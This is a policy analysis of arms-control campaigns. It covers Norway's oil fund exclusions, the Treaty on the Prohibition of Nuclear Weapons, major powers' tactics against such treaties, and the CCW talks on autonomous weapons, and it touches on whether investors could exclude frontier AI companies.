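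Another proposal could weaken stigma more directly. Under it, the Council on Ethics would no longer recommend exclusions, and its reports would not automatically become public. The Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* explains that the council already keeps its risk assessments of companies private under the temporary rules. Excluding a company without publishing the reasons might still address Norway's own ethical concerns, but it would give campaigners and other investors much less to use. Public consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and parliament will probably vote in the middle of that year, according to Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*.

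### Autonomous weapons and AI companies

Norway has considered excluding the makers of autonomous weapons since at least 2020, when an earlier state committee proposed adding lethal autonomous weapons to the fund's list. Dagsavisen's *Utvalg foreslår nytt kriterium om våpensalg for oljefondet* quotes the committee's reasoning that such weapons make it unclear who is responsible for the use of force. According to ForUM's *Hvor ansvarlig er Oljefondet*, the government preferred to wait and left them out when it revised the guidelines in 2021.

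In September 2026, Norges Røde Kors asked again for the fund to exclude companies that make autonomous weapons designed to operate without meaningful human control or designed to attack people. The exclusion would mainly cover the final manufacturer, but also suppliers of the software that identifies and selects targets and makes the final decision to use force. A joint letter published by Den norske kirke, the Church of Norway, cites Israel's use of Lavender, a program that identified people as targets in Gaza, to support its request for action. Lavender shows how hard it would be to decide which products the exclusion should cover, because the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon does not include advisory software. None of the main changes reported from the Gjedrem committee would exclude makers of autonomous weapons.

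No large public fund appears to have excluded a company for developing frontier AI. Campaigners for such an exclusion would have no treaty ban to cite, so they could not argue that investors were assisting a prohibited act. They would have to argue that investors were complicit in some expected harm, which Tjøtta considers the weakest part of the Norwegian reasoning.

Because AI companies make up a larger share of the market than arms makers, boycotting them would be somewhat more effective but much more expensive for investors. Ten companies, mainly American technology giants such as Nvidia, Apple and Amazon, make up more than 20 percent of the value of the Norwegian fund's shares. Suppose investors with 10 percent of all wealth refused to hold a group of AI companies that made up 20 percent of the market and had a correlation of 0.9 with the rest. By Berk and van Binsbergen's formula, those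 companies would have to offer about 2.5 basis points more in annual returns, or $250,000 a year on $1 billion. That is more than seven times the effect of the same boycott on the arms makers, but still trivial for a company expecting large profits from AI. The boycotting investors would also have to do without a fifth of the market.

A government may respond to that prospect by suspending its rules, as Norway did. Stoltenberg feared that the grounds for selling Caterpillar could be used to exclude every large technology company, and IPE, a pensions news service, reports that this risk was part of the reason for the suspension.

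## 2010–2026: the nuclear weapons ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017, has not removed any warheads because no nuclear-armed state has joined. Members of the landmine and cluster munition bans, by contrast, destroyed millions of weapons. The nuclear ban's supporters hope to change the behaviour of states outside the treaty, which makes it the closest precedent for a treaty on frontier AI written by countries that do not build the technology.

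### From deterrence to casualties

In 2007, Australian members of an international doctors' movement against nuclear war founded the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in Melbourne, modelling it on the landmine campaign. Nuclear diplomacy at the time centred on the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five states as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and requires every party to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. By 2010, many governments without nuclear weapons thought the five had not met that obligation.

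In April 2010, the ICRC's president called for an end to the era of nuclear weapons. A month later, the NPT's members jointly expressed concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of using these weapons. Sixteen governments built on this phrase in a joint statement in 2012. By April 2015, 159 governments supported a similar statement.

Norway invited governments to Oslo in March 2013 to discuss what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether anyone could help them. Delegates from 127 states came. The Norwegian chair concluded that no state or international body could adequately handle even the immediate emergency. Mexico hosted 146 states in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria hosted 158 in Vienna that December. The five recognised nuclear powers stayed away from the first two conferences, but the United States and Britain attended the third.

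Campaigners relied on testimony from survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and nuclear tests, on histories of accidents and false alarms, and on models of nuclear war's effects. Climate scientists had calculated that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs could put about five million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and damage harvests around the world. Ira Helfand, an American doctor, estimated in 2013 that the resulting famine could threaten two billion people. These estimates depend heavily on how much soot from burning cities would reach the stratosphere, and researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, later calculated a much smaller effect.

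Mines Action Canada argues that the prospect of harm across borders also gave every state a stake in the talks, whether or not it had a nuclear-armed neighbour. Governments without expertise in deterrence could still ask what would happen to their food supply.

At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria pledged to work to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and more than 120 governments eventually endorsed the pledge. Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons outright, but no global treaty did the same for nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers denied that there was a gap, since they considered the NPT the proper framework for disarmament.

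### A majority vote instead of a veto

The NPT's members failed to agree at their next review, in May 2015. That December the UN General Assembly set up a working group on disarmament, which met in Geneva in 2016. Mines Action Canada describes such meetings as "open to all states and blockable by none". The nuclear-armed states boycotted the group, though many of their allies attended. In August, after Australia asked for a vote, the group voted 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions, to recommend negotiations on a ban.

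Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the effort to turn this recommendation into a negotiating mandate. The General Assembly approved the mandate in December 2016 by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. Nuclear-armed states and their allies, many of them under American pressure, cast most of the votes against it.

Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica chaired the negotiations, which took place in New York in March, June and July 2017. Any UN member could take part. The landmine talks had set a condition for entry, but the nuclear talks did not need one because nearly all the opponents refused to come. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend, after its parliament urged the government to take part. On 7 July it cast the only vote against the treaty, and Singapore abstained.

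The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, make, possess, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not host another country's nuclear weapons or help anyone do what the treaty bans. A nuclear-armed state can join after destroying its arsenal, or join first and destroy the arsenal under an agreed plan. The treaty allows no reservations. It took effect on 22 January 2021, 90 days after Honduras became the fiftieth state to ratify it.

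Mines Action Canada points out that almost 72 years passed between the bombing of Hiroshima and the adoption of the treaty. It concludes that banning weapons before anyone uses them is much easier, and that states should have prohibited nuclear weapons in 1945. But the UN's first resolution sought their elimination in January 1946, when only the United States had them. That early effort failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether inspection or disarmament should come first.

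### How the ban is supposed to work

The first step is to put nuclear weapons in the same legal category as poison gas and biological weapons. Supporters expect this to stigmatize nuclear weapons, so that possessing them is seen less as a mark of great-power status and more as a breach of a common standard. Some call the result a "constructivist" treaty, meant to build a norm among states rather than record a bargain between them.

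Campaigners then use the norm inside countries that have not joined. ICAN asks members of parliament to sign a pledge to work for the treaty, and asks cities to appeal to their national governments. It has concentrated on democracies that rely on American nuclear weapons. Voters in these countries can replace their governments, and some of the countries host the weapons. If several allies refused to host or plan for nuclear weapons, the United States would find its nuclear strategy harder to carry out. Campaigners also press banks and pension funds to stop financing companies that produce nuclear weapons.

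The last step is the least certain. A nuclear-armed government has to decide that the damage the weapons do to its reputation, alliances and finances outweighs the security they add. Supporters do not claim that this will happen quickly, which makes the theory hard to test. The survival of the arsenals after five years does not show that the ban has failed, but if the theory has no time limit, any result could be explained away.

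Mines Action Canada takes the hostile reaction of Britain, France and the United States as evidence that they expected the treaty's norms to affect them. That inference is reasonable, but a government may also oppose a treaty because it could divide its alliances. The reaction also does not show that the treaty has since affected the three countries.

In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, China and the United States, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Five months earlier, the treaty's members had condemned "any and all nuclear threats". Campaigners see a connection, and the treaty may have made such language easier to adopt. But Russia's threats during its war in Ukraine are enough to explain the G20 statement, which did not require any country to give up nuclear weapons.

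### Public support for joining

The domestic step of the theory depends on what voters want and how firmly they want it. Japan relies on American nuclear protection and has refused to sign the treaty, but public support for it is high. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) reports a survey of 1,333 people, of whom about 75 percent supported the treaty, 17.7 percent opposed it and 7.3 percent were undecided.

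The same three political scientists tested whether opponents could reduce support for the treaty. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) surveyed 1,219 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to see different messages, including arguments against the treaty and information about what other people thought of it, and compared their answers with those of a control group. They found that both arguments and information about other people's views could change attitudes.

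Reading a message once in a survey differs greatly from a national debate, in which people would hear both sides repeatedly and their party's leaders would tell them what to think. Still, the experiment suggests that campaigners should not treat a large majority in a poll as fixed.

Support may also depend on who else joins. *When Do the Dutch Want to Join the Nuclear Ban Treaty?* (2021), by Onderco, Smetana, van der Meer and Etienne, found that the Dutch public was much more willing for the Netherlands to join alongside nuclear-armed states or NATO allies than alone. This complicates a strategy that needs some allied country to join first.

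Even firm support for joining the treaty may not move a government if few people base their vote on the issue. Suppose 750 of 1,000 voters favour joining and 177 oppose it, roughly the proportions in Japan. If ten supporters would switch to a party that promised to join, but 30 opponents would leave it for fear of losing American protection, the party would lose a net 20 votes by making the promise. Polls that measure only support for the treaty cannot show how many people would change their vote over it.

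### The main objections

Critics say the treaty does not address the reason states have nuclear weapons. A government that believes its arsenal prevents an invasion will not give it up just because other governments disapprove. Supporters reply that deterrence can fail through accident or misjudgement, and that this would harm countries that had no say in the policy. This is a serious answer to the claim that nuclear weapons make the world safe, but it gives a nuclear-armed state little reason to disarm before its rivals do.

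Stigma could also put more pressure on democracies than on autocracies. Campaigners can organise freely in Britain and France, but hardly at all in Russia, China or North Korea. If public pressure disarmed only the democracies, the remaining nuclear powers would gain an advantage. Supporters answer that the ban applies equally to all states and that autocracies also care about their standing, particularly among the African, Asian and Latin American states that make up much of the treaty's membership. There is little evidence for the second claim. Russia's nuclear threats have cost it some diplomatic support, but it has continued to make them.

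Critics and supporters of the ban also disagree about verification. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. A standard agreement covers all of a country's nuclear material, and a voluntary Additional Protocol gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activity. The ban requires members to accept at least the standard agreement and to keep any stronger arrangement they already had. Critics wanted it to require all members to accept the Additional Protocol. Supporters point out that the NPT itself does not require this, so the ban slightly raises the minimum for states that had already accepted the protocol.

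The treaty leaves most of the procedure for disarming a nuclear-armed state that joins to be decided later. Members would have to designate an authority to verify the elimination of its weapons. In 2022 they set a limit of ten years for destroying an arsenal and 90 days for removing another country's weapons. Leaving out the rest was partly unavoidable, since states that have never built a warhead know little about how to dismantle one while keeping its design secret. But a nuclear power cannot learn from the treaty how it would check its rivals.

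Critics also feared that the ban would weaken the NPT by giving dissatisfied states a rival forum. The ban's preamble calls the NPT the cornerstone of the disarmament regime, and no member of the ban has left the NPT. VietnamPlus reports that countries and organisations at the ban's 2026 Review Conference affirmed that the two treaties complement each other.

The NPT is nevertheless in poor condition. Its 2026 review failed in May after four weeks, the third in a row to do so, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The two earlier failures had little to do with the ban. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia objected to wording about a Ukrainian nuclear power station it had seized. In 2026 the negotiators disagreed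 about Iran, among other things.

The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* records that a draft late in the 2026 talks still mentioned the ban, even as negotiators removed stronger language on disarmament. IPS, a news agency, found that NPT members seldom acknowledged the ban in their statements. The ban does not seem to have broken the NPT, but it has not persuaded the nuclear powers to take disarmament under that treaty more seriously.

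### Members and warheads

By the end of November 2026 the treaty had 75 states parties and 26 further signatories, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). Together they make up just over half of the states eligible to join. The number of states parties has grown by about four a year since the fiftieth ratification in October 2020. At least 21 of the 122 governments that voted for the text have not signed it. One of them is Sweden, which joined NATO, a nuclear alliance, in 2024.

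Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that the countries outside the treaty include all nine nuclear-armed states, the members of NATO, and Australia, Japan and South Korea, which also rely on American protection. Germany and Norway observed the first two meetings of the treaty's members, in 2022 and 2023, but stayed away from the third in March 2025, a discouraging sign for a strategy that depends on winning over allies.

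The number of nuclear warheads worldwide fell from about 15,000 in 2017, when the treaty was adopted, to 12,241 in January 2025. This happened because the United States and Russia, which own about 90 percent of the warheads, were dismantling old ones they had already retired, not because of the treaty. By SIPRI's estimates, the number available for military use stayed between roughly 9,400 and 9,600 from 2021 to 2025. China's arsenal grew over the same period from about 350 warheads to at least 600. In November 2026 the president of the General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, said he expected the global total to rise. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had expired that February without a replacement.

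### Help for people harmed by testing

The treaty's members have more control over its provisions for victims. Articles 6 and 7 require affected members to assist people harmed by nuclear use or testing and to take steps to clean up contaminated land, with help from other members able to give it.

The arrangement gives the first duty to help survivors to the countries that suffered the tests, because most of the countries responsible are outside the treaty. The Soviet Union carried out 456 tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Britain and the United States tested weapons over islands that now belong to Kiribati. A treaty cannot make non-members pay, but it would have been unfair to leave survivors without help until those countries joined.

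Kazakhstan and Kiribati are working to set up an international trust fund for assistance and clean-up, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms nuclear disarmament commitment at first TPNW review conference*. The fund could be useful even if the nuclear powers never disarm, but its success will depend on money from the treaty's members, few of which are rich.

Survivors also keep attention on harm that continued after the tests. Karina Lester, a Yankunytjatjara Anangu woman from South Australia, told Democracy Now! that the British tests of 1953 blinded her father, Yami Lester, and that her community still feels their effects. France, which tested weapons in Algeria and French Polynesia, is outside the treaty, but ICAN reports that the French National Assembly voted during the Review Conference to expand support for survivors. France had started compensating some survivors in 2010,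 so that policy did not originate with the ban.

### The first Review Conference

The treaty's first Review Conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, with the South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo as president. South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then destroyed all of them. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, rejected the idea that rising tensions justified delay, according to Africanews. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam propone prioridades de acción para impulsar la prohibición de armas nucleares* reports that more than 100 states parties, signatories and observers took part.

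The members planned to agree on a final document with an action plan for the next five years. They wanted to recruit more countries, develop a way to verify disarmament, and do more for victims and contaminated land. Delegates also raised the use of AI in nuclear command and control, the subject of a side event that Austria and Mexico organised with ICAN.

The ban's members have also started formal consultations on their own security concerns, which were on the agenda of their 2025 meeting (United Nations, 2025). In 2016, according to Mines Action Canada, Britain's ambassador had said that the states seeking a ban had no security concerns, unlike the states opposing it. But a country downwind of a nuclear war has a security problem even if it has no enemies. The consultations extend the humanitarian argument to security, the subject on which its critics are strongest.

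The conference was due to finish on 4 December. ICAN had not yet reported agreement on the action plan when it announced the start of that morning's session.

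## 2007–2020: how major powers opposed treaties made without them

In 1997 the United States joined the landmine talks late and failed to win the exceptions it wanted. It stayed out of the negotiations on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons but tried to influence them from outside, often with help from other military powers. Between them, these governments proposed a weaker treaty in a rival forum, lobbied allies over joint operations, told allies how to vote, boycotted talks, urged members to leave, and offered voluntary measures in place of a treaty.

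### A rival treaty on cluster munitions

According to *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, by the British campaign group Article 36, the United States blocked CCW negotiations on cluster munitions in November 2006 with British support. By June 2007, with the Oslo Process under way, the United States supported CCW negotiations, though not a ban. UNIDIR reports that some observers saw the change as a tactic to stop governments from defecting to the Oslo talks.

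The draft protocol that reached the CCW's review conference in November 2011 would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. It would have let states keep newer ones that met its safety requirements and continue using newer ones that did not for 12 years after ratifying.

In his opening statement, the head of the American delegation argued that countries holding 85 to 90 percent of the world's cluster munitions would not join the Oslo ban, and that only this protocol could bind them (Spector (2011), *Now is the Time to Conclude a Legally Binding CCW Protocol*). The 1980 rule alone would prohibit over two million American weapons, about a third of the US stockpile, which he said was more than the Oslo ban had prohibited for all its members combined. His comparison still holds by number of munitions, since those members have now destroyed 1.49 million. It may not hold by number of bomblets,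 because the destroyed weapons contained 179 million and he put the number in the old American weapons at more than 100 million.

Opponents doubted that the 1980 rule would protect many people. In Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*, a diplomat said that banning such old weapons helped civilians only if somebody still intended to use them. Several participants noted that American policy already met or exceeded the draft's requirements. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian official, objected that in return, members of the existing ban would have to give a "seal of approval" to continued use of newer weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) also objects on legal grounds that states had never before adopted a weapons agreement weaker than an existing one on the same subject.

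Some countries that had joined the ban were open to a second agreement. Australia and Germany were willing to work with the draft. Ireland would have accepted a protocol compatible with the ban, according to the records of its parliament, the Oireachtas (2012). Austria, Mexico and Norway offered their own draft, which had fewer binding rules and did not define cluster munitions. They preferred a vague text to a detailed one that authorised weapons they had banned.

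On 25 November more than 50 of the CCW's 114 parties declared that there was no consensus. Smaller states thus blocked the major powers' text under the same rule that military powers had used to block negotiations in 2006. The conference did not agree to any further work on the subject.

The rejection may have had a downside. The draft would have immediately banned transfers of cluster munitions that lacked a safeguard. If the United States had ratified the protocol and stayed in it, the ban could have complicated the American shipments to Ukraine in 2023.

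### Joint operations and Article 21

The United States did not join the Oslo Process, even as an observer, but it lobbied governments that took part. By August 2011 WikiLeaks had published 57 American diplomatic cables on the subject, according to The Monitor's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2011). Many concerned "interoperability", the ability of allied forces to fight together.

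The treaty forbids members to assist anyone in using cluster munitions, so an allied officer who helped plan an American air strike could break his own country's law if the aircraft dropped them. About 15 governments, mostly American allies, formed a loose group during the talks, and many of them shared this worry.

The negotiators responded with Article 21, which allows members to take part in military operations with non-members that "might engage in activities prohibited to a State Party". A member still may not use cluster munitions, or request their use when it alone controls the choice of weapon. Members must also discourage their partners from using them.

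Governments differed over how much help this allowed. By 2011 at least 17 had told the Monitor or stated publicly that deliberate assistance remained illegal, but Australia, Canada and Britain disagreed. Australia's defence department thought its personnel could help plan an operation that might involve a cluster munition attack, and supply intelligence and logistics for it. Canada's chief negotiator, Earl Turcotte, resigned over his government's interpretation.

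The United States gave Article 21 the broadest interpretation. In December 2008 the State Department told Afghanistan that the article covered moving cluster munitions through a member's territory and storing and using them there. Afghanistan had signed the treaty that month despite an American attempt to dissuade it. According to a leaked cable published by Scoop, President Hamid Karzai overruled his foreign minister at the last moment without consulting Washington.

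Campaigners strongly criticised Article 21, which on the American reading would leave little of the ban on assistance. But it also made the treaty easier for American allies to accept, and by November 2011, 20 of NATO's 28 members had signed or ratified it. The coalition probably gained more than it lost, because countries such as Britain and Germany gave up large stockpiles in exchange for a clause about military cooperation with states outside the treaty.

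### Telling allies how to vote

On 17 October 2016, ten days before a UN committee voted on whether to negotiate a nuclear ban, the American mission to NATO sent a paper urging allies and partners to vote against the talks and "not to merely abstain" (Kingston Reif, Arms Control Association, *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks*, 2016). The mission also wanted allies to stay away if the talks went ahead.

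Xanthe Hall, an ICAN campaigner in Germany, describes the paper's reasoning in *NATO Shores Up Hegemonial Power Through Nuke Deterrence* (2016). American officials had examined a list of possible treaty provisions and concluded that at least nine would directly affect their ability to defend allies. An ally that joined such a treaty might feel obliged to block all of NATO's nuclear cooperation, even if it hosted none of the weapons. The United States might also have to stop reassuring allies by flying nuclear-capable bombers over their territory, and could no longer refuse to say whether its ships carried nuclear weapons.

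PAX's *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016) replied that the list only compiled suggestions, and that a ban would not stop members from taking part in military alliances. The American fears were still reasonable, because the final treaty prohibits hosting nuclear weapons and assisting with their use, and has no equivalent of Article 21.

Opponents had been calling a ban without the nuclear powers meaningless, so campaigners thought the paper exposed a contradiction. ICAN's *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* (2016) treats the paper as evidence that American officials expected the treaty to have a significant effect. But the opponents' claim and ICAN's could both be true, since a ban might eliminate no warheads and still make it harder for NATO to plan their use. The paper does support ICAN's decision to concentrate on American allies.

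The committee approved the talks by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. Every NATO member voted against except the Netherlands, which abstained under pressure from its parliament. Norway, which had led the cluster munitions ban, voted against the talks. Its foreign minister, Børge Brende, refused to support proposals that would weaken NATO, and doubted that a ban that no nuclear-armed state joined would advance disarmament (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Norway votes against nuclear disarmament resolution in the UN* (2016)).

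It is hard to tell how many votes the American paper changed, because governments like Norway's had their own reasons to protect the alliance. Hall also counted at least seven states that voted on the committee's other resolutions but not on this one. She saw the Afghan delegate leave the room just before the vote and return afterwards. Their absence is not proof of pressure, but some of these states may have wanted to avoid displeasing the United States or Russia.

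### The boycott of the nuclear talks

When negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons opened on 27 March 2017, the American ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, led a protest outside with her British and French colleagues. About 40 countries stayed away. The British ambassador said that the negotiations "cannot and will not work" (Rycroft, 2017, *A step-by-step approach to global nuclear disarmament is what we need*).

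After the treaty's adoption in July, the three governments declared that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it", as TASS's *UK, US, France not to sign nuclear weapons ban treaty* reports. Such a refusal also has a legal use, because a state that consistently objects to a rule while it is becoming customary international law is generally not bound by it. Early and repeated objections therefore protect the state if the treaty later gains wide acceptance.

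The boycott kept the states with nuclear weapons, and most of their allies, from shaping the text. Sweden and Switzerland wanted to strengthen inspections by referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol, but Brazil objected to making it mandatory and the chair left it out (Sanders-Zakre (2017), in *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*). The absent governments later criticised the treaty's verification, though they had given up the chance to support the Swedish and Swiss proposal. The outcome suited them better when Cuba and Iran proposed banning the financing of nuclear weapons and their transit through members' territory, which failed because Brazil and Mexico opposed it.

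### The major powers' reasons

The United States, Britain and France argued that nuclear deterrence had been essential to keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. The United States has also promised to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, a promise it could not keep under a treaty that forbids even threatening to use them. Austria's ambassador replied that if nuclear weapons were indispensable for security, more states might want them.

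Haley mainly argued that a ban would restrain only governments that kept their word. She doubted that anyone expected North Korea to accept one, according to Rediff's *'We have to be realistic'* (2017). North Korea had voted to start the talks and then boycotted them, which gives some support to her distrust of declarations.

This is a good reason for the United States not to disarm alone, but it does not explain why Costa Rica or Austria should refuse to renounce weapons they never had. To oppose the treaty itself, the nuclear powers needed to show that it would do harm even if they did not join. The United Kingdom, United States and France's *Explanation of vote* argued that the treaty would deepen divisions within the NPT and distract from practical steps that all sides could verify.

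Those steps had led to some reductions. Haley said the United States had cut its arsenal by 85 percent since the NPT took effect, and Britain had cut its nuclear forces by more than half since the height of the Cold War. But the American ambassador Robert Wood acknowledged in October 2016 that some states were unwilling to make further reductions and others were building more weapons. The gradual approach, like the ban, therefore faced nuclear-armed governments that did not want to disarm.

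The nuclear powers were also less united than the joint protest suggested. A Russian official called the plan for a ban "catastrophic" and "treacherous", while China, India and Pakistan abstained in the 2016 vote.

### The letter urging members to leave

By October 2020 the nuclear ban had 47 of the 50 ratifications it needed. The United States wrote to governments that had ratified or acceded to say they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw. The Associated Press obtained the letter, and the Los Angeles Times published its report, *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2020). American officials acknowledged each country's sovereign right to join but argued that the treaty "turns back the clock on verification and disarmament" and endangered the NPT.

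The fiftieth ratification came on 24 October, three days after the report. None of the members withdrew. Withdrawing would have required a government that had just won approval for the treaty at home to reverse itself publicly at American request, for no obvious gain. ICAN's director, Beatrice Fihn, used the letter to argue that nuclear-armed states were panicking.

Discouraging governments seems to work better before they join the treaty than after. Chatham House (2021) found that some NATO partner countries had stayed out, often because they feared for their security and their cooperation with NATO.

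### Voluntary measures in place of a treaty

In mid-2008, soon after governments agreed on the cluster munitions ban in Dublin, the Pentagon adopted its own policy, under which American forces would no longer use cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 percent after 2018. When the CCW protocol failed in 2011, the American delegation promised to continue this voluntary policy and encouraged other countries to adopt similar ones.

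The Pentagon abandoned the policy in 2017, before the limit took effect. Officials could drop the policy with a new directive, whereas leaving a treaty would have required formal notice to the other members and probably an argument with allies. Even by the Pentagon's own figures, some of the shells the United States sent to Ukraine in 2023 could exceed the abandoned limit.

The nuclear ban's opponents offered both voluntary and binding alternatives. In July 2017 Christopher Ford, a White House official, invited the ban's "more thoughtful" supporters to help with measures such as securing nuclear material and improving communication between nuclear powers in a crisis. These measures could reduce the risk of an accidental war, which the ban does not do directly. The three Western powers also supported bringing the nuclear test ban treaty into force and negotiating a treaty to end the production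 of material for warheads. But the United States had not ratified the test ban, and the Conference on Disarmament had failed for two decades to negotiate the treaty on warhead material. In October 2025 the three governments were still recommending "an incremental, verifiable approach" (France's *Explanation of vote* (2025)).

### Which methods worked

None of the major powers' methods stopped a treaty once willing governments had begun negotiating in a forum where no country had a veto. The major powers have had more success where a treaty's supporters remain in a forum that requires consensus, as in the long CCW talks on autonomous weapons. In 2006 the United States refused to negotiate on cluster munitions in the CCW, which could have delayed a treaty for years if Norway had not taken the negotiations elsewhere. The United States offered to negotiate in the CCW after the Oslo Process had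 started.

Pressure on allies did the most to limit a treaty's reach, but its effect depended on the weapon. Most NATO members accepted the cluster munitions ban despite American opposition, whereas none has joined the nuclear ban. Unlike cluster munitions, nuclear weapons are part of NATO's common defence, so American pressure over the nuclear ban reinforced what most allied governments already believed. Article 21 of the cluster munitions ban encouraged American allies to join but limited the ban by reducing what membership required of them.

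The rival protocol probably strengthened the coalition. It forced more than 50 governments to defend the ban in public three years after its signing, and to choose it over an agreement that the largest producers were willing to accept. The 2020 letter gave campaigners useful publicity but came too late to stop the treaty from taking effect. The boycott helped to keep allies away, but it also made the treaty easier to finish and left the drafting to governments without nuclear weapons.

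## 2012–2026: the attempt to regulate autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the first AI systems that a humanitarian disarmament campaign has tried to limit. More governments support negotiations on them than started the landmine or cluster munitions process, but none has started a separate process outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where one state can block a decision. Talks in the CCW began in 2014, and in November 2026 its members agreed to continue them until 2028 without deciding whether the result will be legally binding.

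### From a ban to a two-part rule

In October 2012 Human Rights Watch, Article 36, PAX, Mines Action Canada and several other groups agreed to campaign together. They launched their coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, in London the following April. Many of the founders had worked on the earlier bans. Jody Williams, for example, had coordinated the landmine campaign. They wanted governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before armies deployed them, as governments had done with blinding lasers.

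A simple ban was hard to define because autonomy is a capability that many existing weapons have to some degree. Navies, for example, were unlikely to give up the automatic guns that protect their ships from missiles.

By 2022 the campaign was asking for a two-part rule. Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, along with any that target people, and regulate all others. The ICRC had proposed something similar a year earlier. Many governments accepted this two-part structure but not all of the content. At a CCW meeting in July 2022, seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed prohibiting only weapons entirely outside human control.

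Three hypothetical weapons show how the campaign's version would work. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles would stay legal, because it fires at objects and the crew can switch it off. A drone that searches a few square kilometres for tanks would also stay legal, within limits on time and area, if its operator could predict what it would attack. The same drone would become illegal if its owner set it to hunt infantry, even if it made fewer mistakes than a soldier. The change might be a software update, which an inspector could not see from outside.

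At the July 2022 meeting, Russia, India and the United States argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Russia added that machines cannot panic. If the weapons become more accurate than frightened conscripts, their accuracy will be a serious argument against a ban. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, rejects this argument on principle in Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots*. She considers it wrong to let an algorithm decide who dies, and does not think better technology could fix that.

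### Why campaigners went to the CCW

The political scientist Charli Carpenter argues in World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* that campaigners went to the CCW to recruit a coalition, without expecting to persuade the opponents who had a veto there. Only governments can host a treaty conference, so campaigners must first find sympathetic diplomats, and the diplomats who deal with inhumane weapons meet at the CCW.

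At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, most members wanted a binding treaty, but Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed one. The conference told its expert group only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Writing afterwards, Carpenter thought this failure would help the campaign, because similar failures had led to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. She predicted that governments would not wait another five years, and that their next meeting about a treaty would be outside Geneva. Five years later, governments were in Geneva again, trying to agree on a mandate by consensus.

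The CCW talks had gone badly in the meantime. In March 2022 Russia, whose delegates could not travel to Geneva, refused to adopt an agenda, and the experts spent two of their five days on procedure. That year Human Rights Watch urged supporters to leave the CCW.

Supporters of a treaty looked for allies outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons talks but did not leave them. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American states endorsed a call for urgent treaty negotiations. That October, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Protect Humanity from Killer Robots* (2023). In April 2024, Austria hosted delegates from more than 140 states in Vienna. The meeting could have started a standalone process, but Austria did not follow it with negotiations.

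### What the General Assembly votes measure

Austria also took the subject to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on a draft resolution each autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes on it in December.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | A report on governments' views |
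| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Finish the CCW talks with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Vote usually in December | Advance to negotiations in the CCW |

The requests have become stronger, but support has hardly changed. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, then against in 2025 and 2026. In October 2026 Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea also voted against, and China abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

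The consultations took place in May 2025. Nag (2025), a software executive, wrote in *Killer Robots Back on the Agenda* that the resolution that called for them had broken "Geneva's grip" on the subject. But the next two resolutions asked the CCW to continue the work.

The 2026 resolution that 163 states voted for calls for "an instrument" without saying that it must be binding, so they did not vote for a treaty. In other counts, support falls as the commitment becomes more specific. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) cites a count of 130 countries in favour of a new treaty. By September 2026, 76 had supported moving to negotiations on one, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of these were among the CCW's 128 members. At the November conference, about a dozen supported a one-year deadline.

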